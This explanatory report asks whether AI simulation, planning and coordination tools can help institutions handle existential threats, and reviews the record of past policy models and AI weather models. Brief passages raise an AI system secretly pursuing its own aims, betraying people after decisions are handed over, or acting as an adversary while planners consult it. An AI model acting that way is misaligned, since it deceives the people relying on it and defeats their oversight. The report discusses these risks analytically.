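# Can AI help institutions manage long-horizon existential threats? Simulation, planning and their limits

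## What is being proposed, and for which threats?

An existential threat is a danger that could kill all of humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The standard natural example is an asteroid about ten kilometres across, like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are human-made dangers that may also qualify. Many of these threats are also long-horizon, meaning that they unfold over decades or take decades to prepare for, so the people who make the decisions rarely see the results. A minister who approves a coal-fired power station this year commits the country to perhaps forty years of emissions, and the resulting warming will continue after everyone in the cabinet has died.

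Some researchers and officials propose using AI to help governments and international bodies manage long-horizon existential threats. AI would simulate the effects of policies, search for the best sequence of decisions, and help many parties agree and act together. The proposals range from using AI as a drafting aid to handing most major decisions over to machines, and they share terms that people tend to blur together in everyday speech.

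### Models, forecasts and scenarios

A model is a simplified description of part of the world, usually equations or program rules, that someone can run to see what follows from stated assumptions. In a very simple model of an epidemic, each infected person infects R others, so one imported case leads to Rⁿ new infections in the nth round of transmission. The tenth round brings 1,024 new infections if R is 2, but about 58 if closing schools lowers R to 1.5. Each calculation is a simulation, which is a run of the model under chosen starting conditions and policies.

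A forecast states how likely an event is in the real world, and neither figure does that. "There is a 20 per cent chance that the World Health Organization will declare a new international emergency next year" is a forecast, because anyone can score it against what happened once the year is over. A conditional forecast also assumes some condition, for instance that governments have stockpiled vaccines by then.

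A scenario is a possible course of events that planners use to test a plan, without saying how likely it is. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 until 2040. The group calls the story "a recommendation, not a prediction".

Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. The future of AI is a fair example. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) responded to this uncertainty by writing five scenarios for policymakers, including one in which AI's abilities level off.

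Lock-in means that a decision, institution or set of values has become very hard or impossible to reverse. For example, the United States Constitution gives every state two senators regardless of population, and it forbids any amendment that would take away a state's equal vote without that state's consent, so the smallest states would have to agree to give up their own influence.

### Why institutions handle these threats badly

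Elections come every few years, while the benefit of preparing for a disaster may arrive decades later or, if the preparation works, go unnoticed. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) examined whether voters reward preparation, using American data on natural disasters, government spending and election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness was worth about $15 in avoided damage.

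Researchers disagree about whether voters are so short-sighted. Bechtel and Mannino traced opposition to preparedness spending to poor information about its advantages, not to a lack of personal experience with disasters (WashU, *Preparation versus relief*, 2021). Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor concluded that voters care more about preparedness than legislators suppose (2035 Initiative, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*). If voters and legislators are misinformed, better analysis from AI might change what governments spend, but if voters simply discount the future, better simulations won't change politicians' incentives.

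The benefits also go to people the government does not answer to. If the United States alone pays for a defence against asteroids, its citizens receive only about 4 per cent of the protection, because they make up about 4 per cent of the world's population. A government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens will therefore turn down projects that would be well worth their cost to the world as a whole. Later generations have no vote in any country. Wales has appointed a commissioner who speaks for them and can advise but cannot veto decisions.

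The hardest obstacle is the lack of feedback. Societies learned to manage fires, floods and financial panics by suffering many of them. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a lecture at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, used the title phrase for catastrophes too rare to learn from in this way. People judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and there are no examples of a catastrophe that has never happened. Their concern also fails to grow in proportion to the number of possible victims. The public is often more worried than experts about familiar hazards, but Wiener argues that it is less worried than they are about rare catastrophes. He bases the case for acting in advance more on the impossibility of learning from experience than on uncertainty itself, and warns that a hasty precaution against one catastrophe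 can raise the risk of another.

Simulation appeals to planners because it in effect substitutes for experience they lack. Most of the trouble with it arises because they would need that same experience to check the simulation.

### Three jobs for AI

*Design sketches* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how AI might simulate policy options. It comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the proposed system, a user describes a situation and a possible intervention. The system identifies the main actors and forces, then simulates events step by step. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the actors, while a separate "game-master" system works out the combined result of their decisions. The system repeats the simulation hundreds of times and reports the common outcomes and the points where events could have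 gone differently.

Suppose a health ministry runs 300 simulations with a vaccine stockpile and 300 without, and the outbreak escapes control in 90 of the first set and 180 of the second. The difference between 30 and 60 per cent is a fact about the model. It is a conditional forecast only if there are grounds for thinking the model behaves like the world. The usual grounds are validation, or checking a model's output against real events that nobody used to build it. Forethought concedes that any bias in the game-master distorts everything that follows, and that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. For a threat with a fifty-year horizon, that check would be fifty years away. Developers can try the method on past events or compare it with expert judgement, but neither fully settles whether the output is more than a coherent story.

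Geoff Mulgan, a former head of the British government's Strategy Unit, proposes a slower and more public version in *Knowledge Twins* (2026). Each ministry would maintain an open account of what it believes causes what, drawing on formal evidence, current data and practitioners' tacit knowledge, with government LLMs doing much of the synthesis. The subjects would include biological risks and climate tipping points. Outsiders could then question a ministry's assumptions about pandemics much as independent institutions already question its budget figures. A paper on simulated AI regulation, *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), proposes a narrower role for such simulations, which it says belong in the early phases of planning and should never replace the people who decide.

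When an AI searches for the best path, it proposes policies as well as tracing their effects. This is needed partly because there are too many possible plans for a committee to examine. A government that faces ten successive decisions in a transition to a new energy system, or to a world with superintelligence, with three options at each, has 59,049 possible sequences. Search methods look for good sequences without trying every one, usually by making a small change to the current plan and keeping it if the result scores better.

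A small experiment in RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) applied that principle to ordinary policy. The researchers instructed an LLM to play virtual stakeholders, each with particular concerns, who criticised a draft and suggested changes. The LLM accepted the suggestions that improved overall satisfaction with the requirements, wrote a new draft and submitted it to the same stakeholders again. For a strategy to reduce violent crime, this process produced a draft that was more detailed and closer to the evidence than the one the LLM wrote from a plain request. The researchers tested the quality of the document, not its effect on crime, and RAND recommends such drafts only as a way to start a discussion among people. The process improves whatever the virtual stakeholders reward, so its value depends on how well they represent real ones.

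A good plan may still need the consent of dozens of governments that keep secrets and have reasons to distrust one another. Coordination is therefore a separate task from planning. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes AI systems that would bargain for each party and find complicated deals in minutes, and trusted systems that could confirm compliance without revealing what they inspected. The main attraction is speed, because treaty talks commonly last for years.

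### The argument for building the tools early

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) make the general case for such tools in *AI Tools for Existential Security*. They regard rapid AI progress as the greatest driver of existential risk today, but argue that some applications of AI could reduce that risk. Epistemic tools, such as automated forecasting, fact-checking and assistance with philosophical questions, would help people see what is coming and think about it clearly. Coordination tools would help them negotiate, monitor treaties and share sensitive information safely. Their "risk-targeted" tools would address particular dangers directly, by automating AI safety research, strengthening information security or screening for dangerous pathogens. These tools go beyond planning because they put a strategy into effect.

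Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that companies will build many of these tools anyway, and they doubt that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades. But they argue that months may be enough. If AI able to help design a dangerous virus arrives in month 27, and AI able to screen orders for such viruses arrives in month 30, the world is exposed for three months. If the screening tool is sped up by six months, it arrives three months before the danger. They add in a footnote that arriving first is not enough, because people also need time to build the systems that depend on the new capability. In this example, firms that make DNA would have to install the screening software before it protected anyone.

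They also argue that one laboratory or foundation can often speed up a useful tool by itself, for instance by assembling training data or paying for computing time, whereas delaying a harmful technology may require wide agreement. They therefore suggest that perhaps 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools.

The timing argument is persuasive where AI determines how quickly the danger grows, as with AI safety and engineered pathogens. It is much weaker for asteroids or slow climate change, where six months seldom makes a difference. It also assumes that planners can tell which tools reduce risk and which increase it. This can be hard, for example with coordination tools. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt themselves warn that such tools could help a small clique take and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could lock in choices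 before humanity is wise enough to make them.

### Handing over the decisions, or distrusting the forecasts

A stronger proposal is to give AI control of most high-stakes decisions. The pseudonymous philosophy writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for this in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, on the grounds that AI could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. Of these, speed matters most for existential threats, because during very rapid technological change a danger might develop faster than any human institution could respond. Under the proposal, people should have strong evidence before the transfer that the AI is not secretly pursuing its own aims. The AI should also be far more intelligent than people, have stable preferences but still be willing to revise its values, and have first proved itself on smaller tasks, such as running a company.

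Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project distinguishes between AI systems making decisions autonomously and people being in a position where those systems could betray them. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* relies on this distinction. An institution might accept autonomy in a narrow task while keeping the power to stop it, but the stronger proposal involves both autonomy and exposure to betrayal.

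Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has rejected any such transfer. As quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei compared the case for it to the old defence of autocracy, that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy, and replied that efficiency and security never justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Bentham's Bulldog offers a partial answer, that voters already hand power to representatives. But voters can dismiss representatives, so the comparison holds only to the extent that they could also dismiss the AI. No experiment will resolve the underlying disagreement over whether self-government has value apart from the quality of the decisions it produces.

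Other critics doubt the modest proposals too. In the Atlantic Council's *AI and the future*, Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who directs the think tank's technology programmes, does not trust today's AI to forecast global affairs reliably, because geopolitics depends so much on human decisions, which do not follow predictable patterns. Even a system with complete data on every American football team could not foresee the tackle that ends a star player's season. The 167 foresight experts surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *AI in strategic foresight* valued AI mainly for saving time, and many doubted the quality of its reasoning about the future.

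The football example is a weaker objection than it seems, since no human analyst could foresee the tackle either. Institutions already act on people's guesses, so AI forecasts should be compared with those. Forethought rates current AI forecasters as comparable to strong human ones. The objection is still right that some parts of the world are harder to model than others, but that applies to human and AI forecasters alike.

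### What has to be modelled

Threats differ greatly in this respect. For an asteroid, planners need little beyond physics. Its path depends on gravity and a few small forces, such as the push of sunlight, and predicting the path does not itself change it. Astronomers constantly test the equations for these forces on other objects.

Climate change and natural pandemics depend on human behaviour as well as natural processes. Physics determines how much a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet, but emissions in 2060 will depend on prices, inventions and elections. In a real epidemic, R falls when rising deaths lead people to stay at home and rises when they tire of this and go out again, whereas the model above kept it fixed. People may also respond to an alarming forecast by changing their behaviour enough to make it wrong.

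Nuclear war and the race to develop AI involve opponents who study a plan and adapt to it. Suppose a country builds a shield that stops 90 per cent of incoming warheads, and its rival has 100. A model that treats the rival's arsenal as fixed would predict that ten get through. If the rival responds by building 200 more, thirty get through, three times the prediction, even though the shield works as expected. In AI development, the opponent could also be an AI system with aims of its own, and planners might be consulting that system.

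The boundaries between these threats are not sharp. A pandemic involves an opponent if a terrorist chooses a virus that existing screening will miss. Even deflecting an asteroid is political, because too weak a push may move the point of impact from one country to another. But the ordering, from threats governed by physics, through those that depend on society, to those that involve opponents, still affects whether anyone can validate an AI's models, how far ahead its forecasts hold, and how safely an institution can act on the plan that scores best. Asteroids are the easiest case, so a method's success with them is weak evidence that it would work for nuclear war.

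## How well did planning with computer models work before AI?

Governments and researchers have planned with computer models since the 1960s, and events have tested much of their work. Four well-documented examples are models of the world economy's growth, New York's fire stations, the cost of climate change and the Covid-19 pandemic. In each case the outcome depended partly on what people did, unlike an asteroid's path.

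### World3 and *The Limits to Growth*

In *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) asked how long population and industry could keep growing on a finite planet. They wrote the book for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, business leaders and officials. Its conclusions came from World3, a computer model they had built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They hoped to change how people thought about growth rather than to settle a particular decision.

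World3 consists mainly of stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down over time. The important ones are population, industrial capital (factories and machines), farmland, non-renewable resources and long-lasting pollution. At each step the computer adds what flows into a stock and subtracts what flows out, so next year's population is this year's plus births minus deaths. The flows depend on the stocks, which creates feedback loops. More factories produce more goods, including more machines, so industry tends to grow by a steady percentage each year. Other loops work against growth. As the richest mines run out, industry must put more of its capital into extracting what remains, which leaves less for replacing worn-out factories. Pollution also reduces harvests and shortens lives.

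For the standard run, the team assumed that the world would keep developing much as it had since 1900. World population reaches 6 billion in 2000 and peaks at 7 billion in 2030, according to the online encyclopaedia EncycloReader, while industrial output and food per head both peak in 2015. After these peaks, the economy and the population shrink.

The run begins with enough non-renewable resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows by a fraction g each year, a stock that would last S years at a constant rate lasts only ln(1 + gS)/g years. At 4 per cent growth, the 250-year stock runs out in about 60 years, and doubling it adds only about 16 more.

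The World3 team tested ways to avoid collapse. In one run, they doubled the model's resources and let recycling cut demand for them to a quarter, but pollution then caused a collapse, *Creative Computing* (1976) reported. When they added pollution control, food production fell. *The Limits to Growth* also describes a run in which population stays constant after 1975 but industry still grows until resources run out. Economists objected that World3 largely left out how scarcity raises prices, which leads firms to use less and look for substitutes.

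As a literal forecast, the standard run was right at first and then too gloomy. World population did reach 6 billion around 2000, but it passed 8 billion in 2022, and industrial output per head kept rising after 2015. Later comparisons have been more favourable because researchers looked for whichever of the team's scenarios best fit the data overall. Graham Turner found in 2008 and 2012 that the standard run fit best, according to *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023). In *Update to limits to growth*, Herrington (2021) used a later version of the model and found the best match in two scenarios where growth stops within about a decade. Only one of them ends in collapse, and Herrington notes that the differences in fit between scenarios were rarely large. Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to match recent data and still got a collapse, with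 most of the peaks higher and a few years later.

The scenarios describe much the same growing world until about the present and diverge afterwards, so a good fit so far is weak evidence for which one is right. Dennis Meadows defended the model by citing its fit to the trends of 1900 to 1970, but that is even weaker evidence, because the team already knew those trends when they built the model. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) add in *Understanding Global Systems Today* that some key quantities, such as the remaining resources, are hard to check against available data.

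The predicted collapse is only now becoming testable. According to the environmental website Resilience, total industrial output in the standard run starts falling in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s. But if each recalibration moves the peak a few years later, the prediction will never be proved wrong.

### New York's fire stations

The New York fire models were much smaller, and officials used them to make real decisions. In 1968 the city's fire department began working with the New York City-RAND Institute, a local branch of the research organisation RAND, because the number of alarms was rising fast. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) described a program for comparing rules about where to station fire companies (crews, each with an engine or ladder truck), when to move them and how many to send to an alarm. Deaths were too rare in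 most simulations to distinguish between rules, so analysts relied on substitutes, mainly response time.

A simpler formula helped the analysts choose which stations to close. The average distance to a fire in a district is roughly proportional to √(A/n), where A is the district's area and n is the number of companies free to respond. Removing one of 16 free companies lengthens the average journey by about 3 per cent, but if ten are already out at fires, removing one of the other six lengthens it by about 10 per cent. The analysts looked for areas with short response times, where the city could close a company and still respond as quickly as in other areas of similar hazard. Stations tend to be closest together in old, crowded districts, which also tend to have the most fires, so a rule that sounds fair could direct closures to the places where fires were most common.

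In November 1972 New York disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and permanently moved seven others, according to the modellers' own account, *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*. More cuts followed during the city's financial crisis. Fires destroyed much of the South Bronx during the 1970s.

People still dispute how much the models were to blame. Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, attribute the fires in large part to cuts that the institute and the federal housing department recommended between 1969 and 1976. Segregation by Design's *The Bronx* describes the data as small and biased, and says the analysts ignored the river between Harlem and the South Bronx when they estimated travel times. It counts 13 recommended closures in the Bronx alone, which is hard to reconcile with the modellers' figure of six for the whole city unless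 the two counts cover different periods. Several of the modellers defended their work in the journal *Management Science* in 1980.

The fires had other causes. Evanometrica's *What the New York City Fire Epidemic Can Teach Today's Analysts* (2015) points to budget deficits, which may have reduced building inspections, and to slum clearance, which left whole neighbourhoods abandoned. In *The Fires*, the journalist Joe Flood blames tight finances, reformers who believed in rational management, and a model that reassured them. New Politics' *The Fires Next Time*, a review of the book, objects that Flood plays down race.

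The models cannot have caused the fires, since alarms were already rising sharply when the project began. The 1972 closures affected less than 2 per cent of the city's fire companies, although losing one could matter a great deal to the streets around it. Most likely, the models made cuts easier to defend, and the cuts made fire damage worse in some districts. It is impossible to say how much worse, because nobody knows what would have burned if the stations had stayed open.

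### DICE and the damage from warming

Models of climate policy have to combine physics with economics. The best known is DICE (Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy), which William Nordhaus of Yale University developed in the early 1990s. In DICE, capital, labour and technology produce the world's output, and this production emits carbon dioxide. The gas builds up and warms the planet, which reduces later output. Cutting emissions limits the damage but costs money now. The computer searches for the path of saving and emission cuts that gives the greatest total welfare over several centuries, with later welfare counting for less.

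The result depends heavily on the damage function, the equation that links warming to lost output. In the 2016 version of DICE, the share of output lost is 0.00236 × T², where T is warming in degrees Celsius. Three degrees of warming costs about 2 per cent of output, and six degrees about 8.5 per cent. Six degrees would transform the planet, yet in the model it costs only about as much as three years of ordinary economic growth. On these assumptions, the best policy let the world warm by about 3.5 degrees by 2100.

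In 2010 the US government combined DICE with two similar models to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Its central estimate was about $21 a tonne, and federal agencies used it to judge whether rules such as fuel-efficiency standards were worth their cost.

In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), the economist Robert Pindyck called the models "close to useless" for policy analysis. He argued that neither theory nor data supports any particular damage function at high temperatures, so the modellers had in effect made theirs up. Another economist, Martin Weitzman, had proposed a curve that stays close to Nordhaus's for a little warming but reaches a 50 per cent loss at six degrees, and no observation so far can show which curve is right.

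Pindyck also objected that modellers were free to choose the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a model reduces future costs. Damage of $1 million a century from now counts as about $370,000 today at a rate of 1 per cent, but about $7,600 at 5 per cent. The models also provided little information about catastrophe, which Pindyck considered the main reason to act. He preferred to ask experts for rough probabilities of very bad outcomes and work from those.

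John Weyant defended the models in 2017, as did Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock. A government that regulates emissions puts some value on avoiding them, even if it never states that value. A published model at least lets critics find and change assumptions they dislike, and researchers can improve the damage estimates as evidence comes in. Nordhaus and Lintao Barrage did so in a 2023 version of his model, which raises the estimated loss at three degrees of warming to about 3 per cent.

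This is a fair defence of DICE as a way to lay out an argument about moderate warming. It does little to justify using the model for existential threats, where the results depend on damage at levels of warming that nobody has observed. Pindyck's alternative of asking experts has the same weakness, because they haven't observed that damage either.

### The price of solar power

Researchers can test climate economics without waiting a century by checking its forecasts about clean energy. DICE includes only a general price for replacing fossil fuels, but larger models of energy and the economy include each technology, such as solar power, separately. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams of how quickly the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020.

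| | Yearly fall in cost | What a $100 system of 2010 would cost in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | $77 |
| Fastest projections | just under 6% | about $54 |
| What happened | 15% | $20 |

None of the 2,905 projections came close to the actual outcome. Way and colleagues conclude that treating them as conditional forecasts would have been a mistake. Yet people use models of this kind to advise governments on the cost of cutting emissions.

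The modellers knew that technologies get cheaper with experience, and many used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by a fifth, three doublings roughly halve it. But they also added limits by hand, such as a floor below which the cost could never fall or a cap on how fast solar power could spread. They did this because a model that is given future prices will otherwise build solar plants impossibly fast as soon as they are set to become cheap. Real costs then fell below one floor after another, and because every limit of this kind makes clean energy look more expensive, the errors could not cancel out.

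There may have been a social reason too. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80 per cent fall in ten years, even though one had already happened in solar power.

A much simpler method, Wright's law without the extra limits, applied in 2010, predicted the solar costs of 2020 far more accurately than any of the large models. Way and colleagues use a version that also estimates a margin of error. Researchers had tested it on 50 technologies by making about 6,000 forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, using only the data available at each date. The actual errors were about as large as the method predicted. This is proper validation over a much longer period than most forecasting tests cover. But the method needs a technology with a steady record of improvement, and the large models did better on mature fuels such as coal and gas.

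Forecasters have continued to misjudge solar prices. pv magazine describes a newer comparison of 40 studies and 150 scenarios. A few scenarios matched the fall in prices from 2020 to 2022, but none included the plunge that came when polysilicon, the main raw material, became cheap again after the pandemic.

### Covid-19

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London released the best-known simulation of the Covid-19 pandemic in *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020). The team adapted a program written for influenza, in which millions of simulated people live in households, go to school or work, and infect one another. They assumed that each case would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9 per cent of infected people would die. They also had to guess how people would respond to policies. They guessed, for instance, that half of households would obey a request to quarantine.

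The most famous result was a projection of 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments did nothing and nobody changed their behaviour, a case that Ferguson and colleagues themselves called unlikely. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* recounts that newspapers nevertheless presented the figures as terrifying predictions. Getting close to the British figure didn't really require a simulation. In the model, 81 per cent of people catch the virus, and if 0.9 per cent of those infected die, a population of 65 million would have about 470,000 deaths.

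The simulation was more useful for comparing policies. In its projections, isolating the sick, quarantining their households and shielding people over 70 would halve the deaths, but demand for intensive care would still peak at eight times what hospitals could supply. Only keeping almost everyone apart brought demand within capacity, and the country would need to do that for most of the time until a vaccine arrived. Earlier British planning had assumed half as much demand for intensive care. BuzzFeed reported that Azra Ghani, one of the modellers, told journalists they had expected immunity to build up in the population and now realised that the country could not cope with that. Britain locked down a week later.

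Nobody can check the projection of 510,000 deaths, because the condition it assumed never held. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, ran a rebuilt version of the Imperial team's program and found that it matched British deaths well if each case infected between 3 and 3.5 others at first, more than the Imperial team had assumed. They chose those values after seeing the deaths, so the result shows that the model could describe the first wave, not that it had predicted it. They also point out that the Imperial team had not specifically modelled the lockdown Britain adopted.

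The team's more hopeful projections were much lower than the actual death toll. The team projected between 8,700 and 39,000 deaths over two years if the government used all the main measures early. More than 150,000 people died in Britain in that time. The comparison is rough because the government followed a different policy, the virus spread faster than the team had assumed, and new variants appeared. But a minister who had read the lower figures as a forecast would have been badly misled.

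From April 2020, dozens of teams sent weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States to a central hub, which merged them into one forecast, called an ensemble. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 79 weeks of forecasts with the deaths that states later reported. Their baseline assumed that deaths would stay at last week's level, with a margin based on past changes. For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, the ensemble had 39 per cent less error than the baseline. Its 95 per cent ranges contained the true figure 90 per cent of the time. The ensemble was also more accurate overall than any model in it.

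Accuracy fell quickly as teams forecast further ahead. Across all teams that covered the 50 states, the error was about 76 per cent larger at four weeks than at one week. Only two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors at that range were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. Much of the increase occurred because the models did not allow for new waves. They generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling.

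Forecasts of cases were worse than forecasts of deaths, although planners needed them more because cases rise first. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that the 95 per cent ranges contained the true figure less than half the time while the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing. Forecasters of cases had no early signal as good as the one that recent cases gave forecasters of deaths. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021.

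### Which failures could better computers fix?

In *Requiem for Large-Scale Models* (1973), the planning scholar Douglass Lee reviewed a decade of attempts to simulate whole American cities, mainly to plan land use and transport, and concluded that they had met none of their goals. The models tried to reproduce too much at once, yet their results were too coarse for decision-makers. They were expensive, needed vast amounts of data, and added numerical errors of their own. Their equations often did not behave as the modellers believed, and the more parts a model had, the more ways its errors could interact.

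Greater computing power has solved some of these problems. Rice and colleagues simulated about 70 million people and ran each scenario ten times, which no planner could have done in 1973. A modern routing program would not omit a river, and faster reporting of infections would have helped the Covid forecasters. AI should extend these gains, since it can extract data from documents and satellite images, fit a model to that data and run thousands of variations. It can also write epidemic models.

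But the most serious errors had little to do with computing power. The data for a good forecast of solar costs existed in 2010, and the large teams did worse than a simple curve because of limits they had added. An AI that tested each assumption against past data might have caught that mistake, unless it had learned the same caution from the experts' papers. There are no past data for testing assumptions about the damage from six degrees of warming or the collapse in World3. Without such data, AI could quickly propose many damage functions, but nobody would know which to use.

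Lee advised starting with a particular decision and building the simplest model that could inform it. The solar forecasts support this advice, as does the fact that anyone could easily have estimated the deaths from an unchecked epidemic. The rest of the Covid record supports it less clearly. A single line of arithmetic could not have compared closing schools with shielding old people, and the American ensemble did well by combining many models, some of them complicated.

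AI could make one of Lee's problems worse. Expense used to limit how complicated a model could become, and AI removes much of that limit. If a model contains 20 independent relationships and each has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 36 per cent. Whether one wrong relationship ruins the answer depends on the system, but users of a larger model have to check more relationships to find it.

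Some of the trouble in New York came from questions that better data could not settle. Even with perfect data on travel times, the city would have had to decide whether to judge its fire service by response times, deaths or the number of homes lost, and which neighbourhoods should bear the cuts.

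## Can AI build better models of physical and biological threats?

AI's strongest record in modelling the physical world is in weather forecasting, where scientists have decades of detailed data and can check every forecast within days. Developers use similar methods to imitate climate models. Hurricanes are not an existential threat, but researchers can remove the worst ones from the training data to test whether a model can predict storms more severe than any it was trained on.

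### Learning from past weather

A traditional weather model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move between cells. It calculates the state of the atmosphere a few minutes ahead, then uses that result to go a few minutes further. Modellers have to approximate anything smaller than a cell, such as a single cloud.

An AI weather model contains no such equations. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, describe one called FourCastNet, from the chip company Nvidia. It takes 20 weather variables across the globe and calculates their values six hours later:

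x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

Here x is the state of the atmosphere, M is a neural network and θ is the large set of adjustable numbers inside it. During training, a computer takes the weather from a moment between 1979 and 2015, runs the network, compares the result with the recorded weather six hours later, and adjusts θ slightly to reduce the error. It goes through the whole record more than a hundred times. For a five-day forecast the network runs 20 times, each run after the first starting from the previous output. Such models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the best physical models.

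AI weather models still depend on physics indirectly. The historical record they train on, ERA5, is a reconstruction made by fitting a physical model to past observations, and most AI models also start their forecasts from a similar reconstruction of current conditions. They don't have to solve the physical equations for each forecast, but someone had to solve them to produce the training data.

An AI model's forecasts also depend on how its errors are measured in training. Many models learn to minimise the squared error, which pushes their forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm's winds are equally likely to reach 100 or 200 kilometres an hour, the best forecast by this measure is 150, although neither outcome is close to that. Newer models instead produce an ensemble of forecasts, which can include both outcomes.

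### Hurricanes in 2026

*WeatherNext* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a hurricane model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of a storm's track, strength and wind extent were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The three-day forecasts were typically off by about 100 kilometres in the storm's position.

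The model produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute, so forecasters can now run it 1,000 times for each storm, up from 50 last year. The extra runs make rare outcomes more likely to appear in the forecasts. If a storm has a 1 per cent chance of suddenly strengthening, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of 50 forecasts will show this, but about ten of 1,000 should.

Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that the model's real-time track forecasts for the 2026 season, up to 6 September, beat the US National Hurricane Center's official ones by as much as 30 per cent at five days ahead. Its forecasts of storm strength only matched the official ones, and a method that blends several models and corrects their known biases did better than both. The AI forecasts also changed more from one run to the next. For Hurricane Lowell, which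 brushed Hawaii, the AI model had the smallest track errors overall, but James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. An official who has to order an evacuation may reasonably prefer a steadier forecast, even if it is slightly less accurate.

In 2025 the AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was worse at predicting storms' strength than a guess based on past averages. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* attributes this to the model's training method and a grid too coarse to capture a storm's core. But Google's model does better with about the same grid spacing, so the grid can't be the whole explanation. Google's developers say they do not fully understand why their model works at this resolution.

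### Hiding the strongest storms

All these results are averages over storms that mostly resemble earlier ones. Sun and colleagues asked what happens when a storm is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the AI's training data. Meteorologists use the term "gray swan" for an extreme event that is physically possible but missing from the record.

They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hectopascals. They removed every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals from FourCastNet's training data. This cut about a quarter of the data, including essentially all storms in Categories 3 to 5. To rule out the smaller dataset as the cause of any failure, they trained another version on a set of the same size that kept the strong storms. Two further versions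 each lacked strong storms from only one ocean basin. They trained each version five times from different random starting values and tested them all on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

| What the training data lacked | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, but no strong storms | About the same |
| All Category 3–5 storms | Far too weak |
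| Category 3–5 storms in one ocean basin | In between |

For example, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by about 140 kilometres an hour in a single day in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from the two versions trained on strong storms reached Category 5 pressures, although about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first, then slowly recovering. The forecast pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals for all five days, which would make Lee a moderate Category 3 storm.

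The other storms showed the same pattern. When a forecast began with a weak storm, the storm's growth slowed sharply near the limit of the training data. When a forecast began with a storm already beyond that limit, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts reached very low pressures, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

This error is especially dangerous for an emergency planner because the forecast was reassuring and nothing in it indicated that the model was unreliable for this storm. The usual checks didn't reveal the problem either. The version trained without strong storms was as good as the full one at predicting global weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and even the tracks of the Category 5 storms, since large-scale winds steer a storm and those winds were ordinary. Tropical cyclones occupy only about 0.5 per cent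 of the points in a global climate simulation, according to a figure cited in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026). If a model's errors doubled at those points and stayed the same everywhere else, its average error would rise by about half a per cent.

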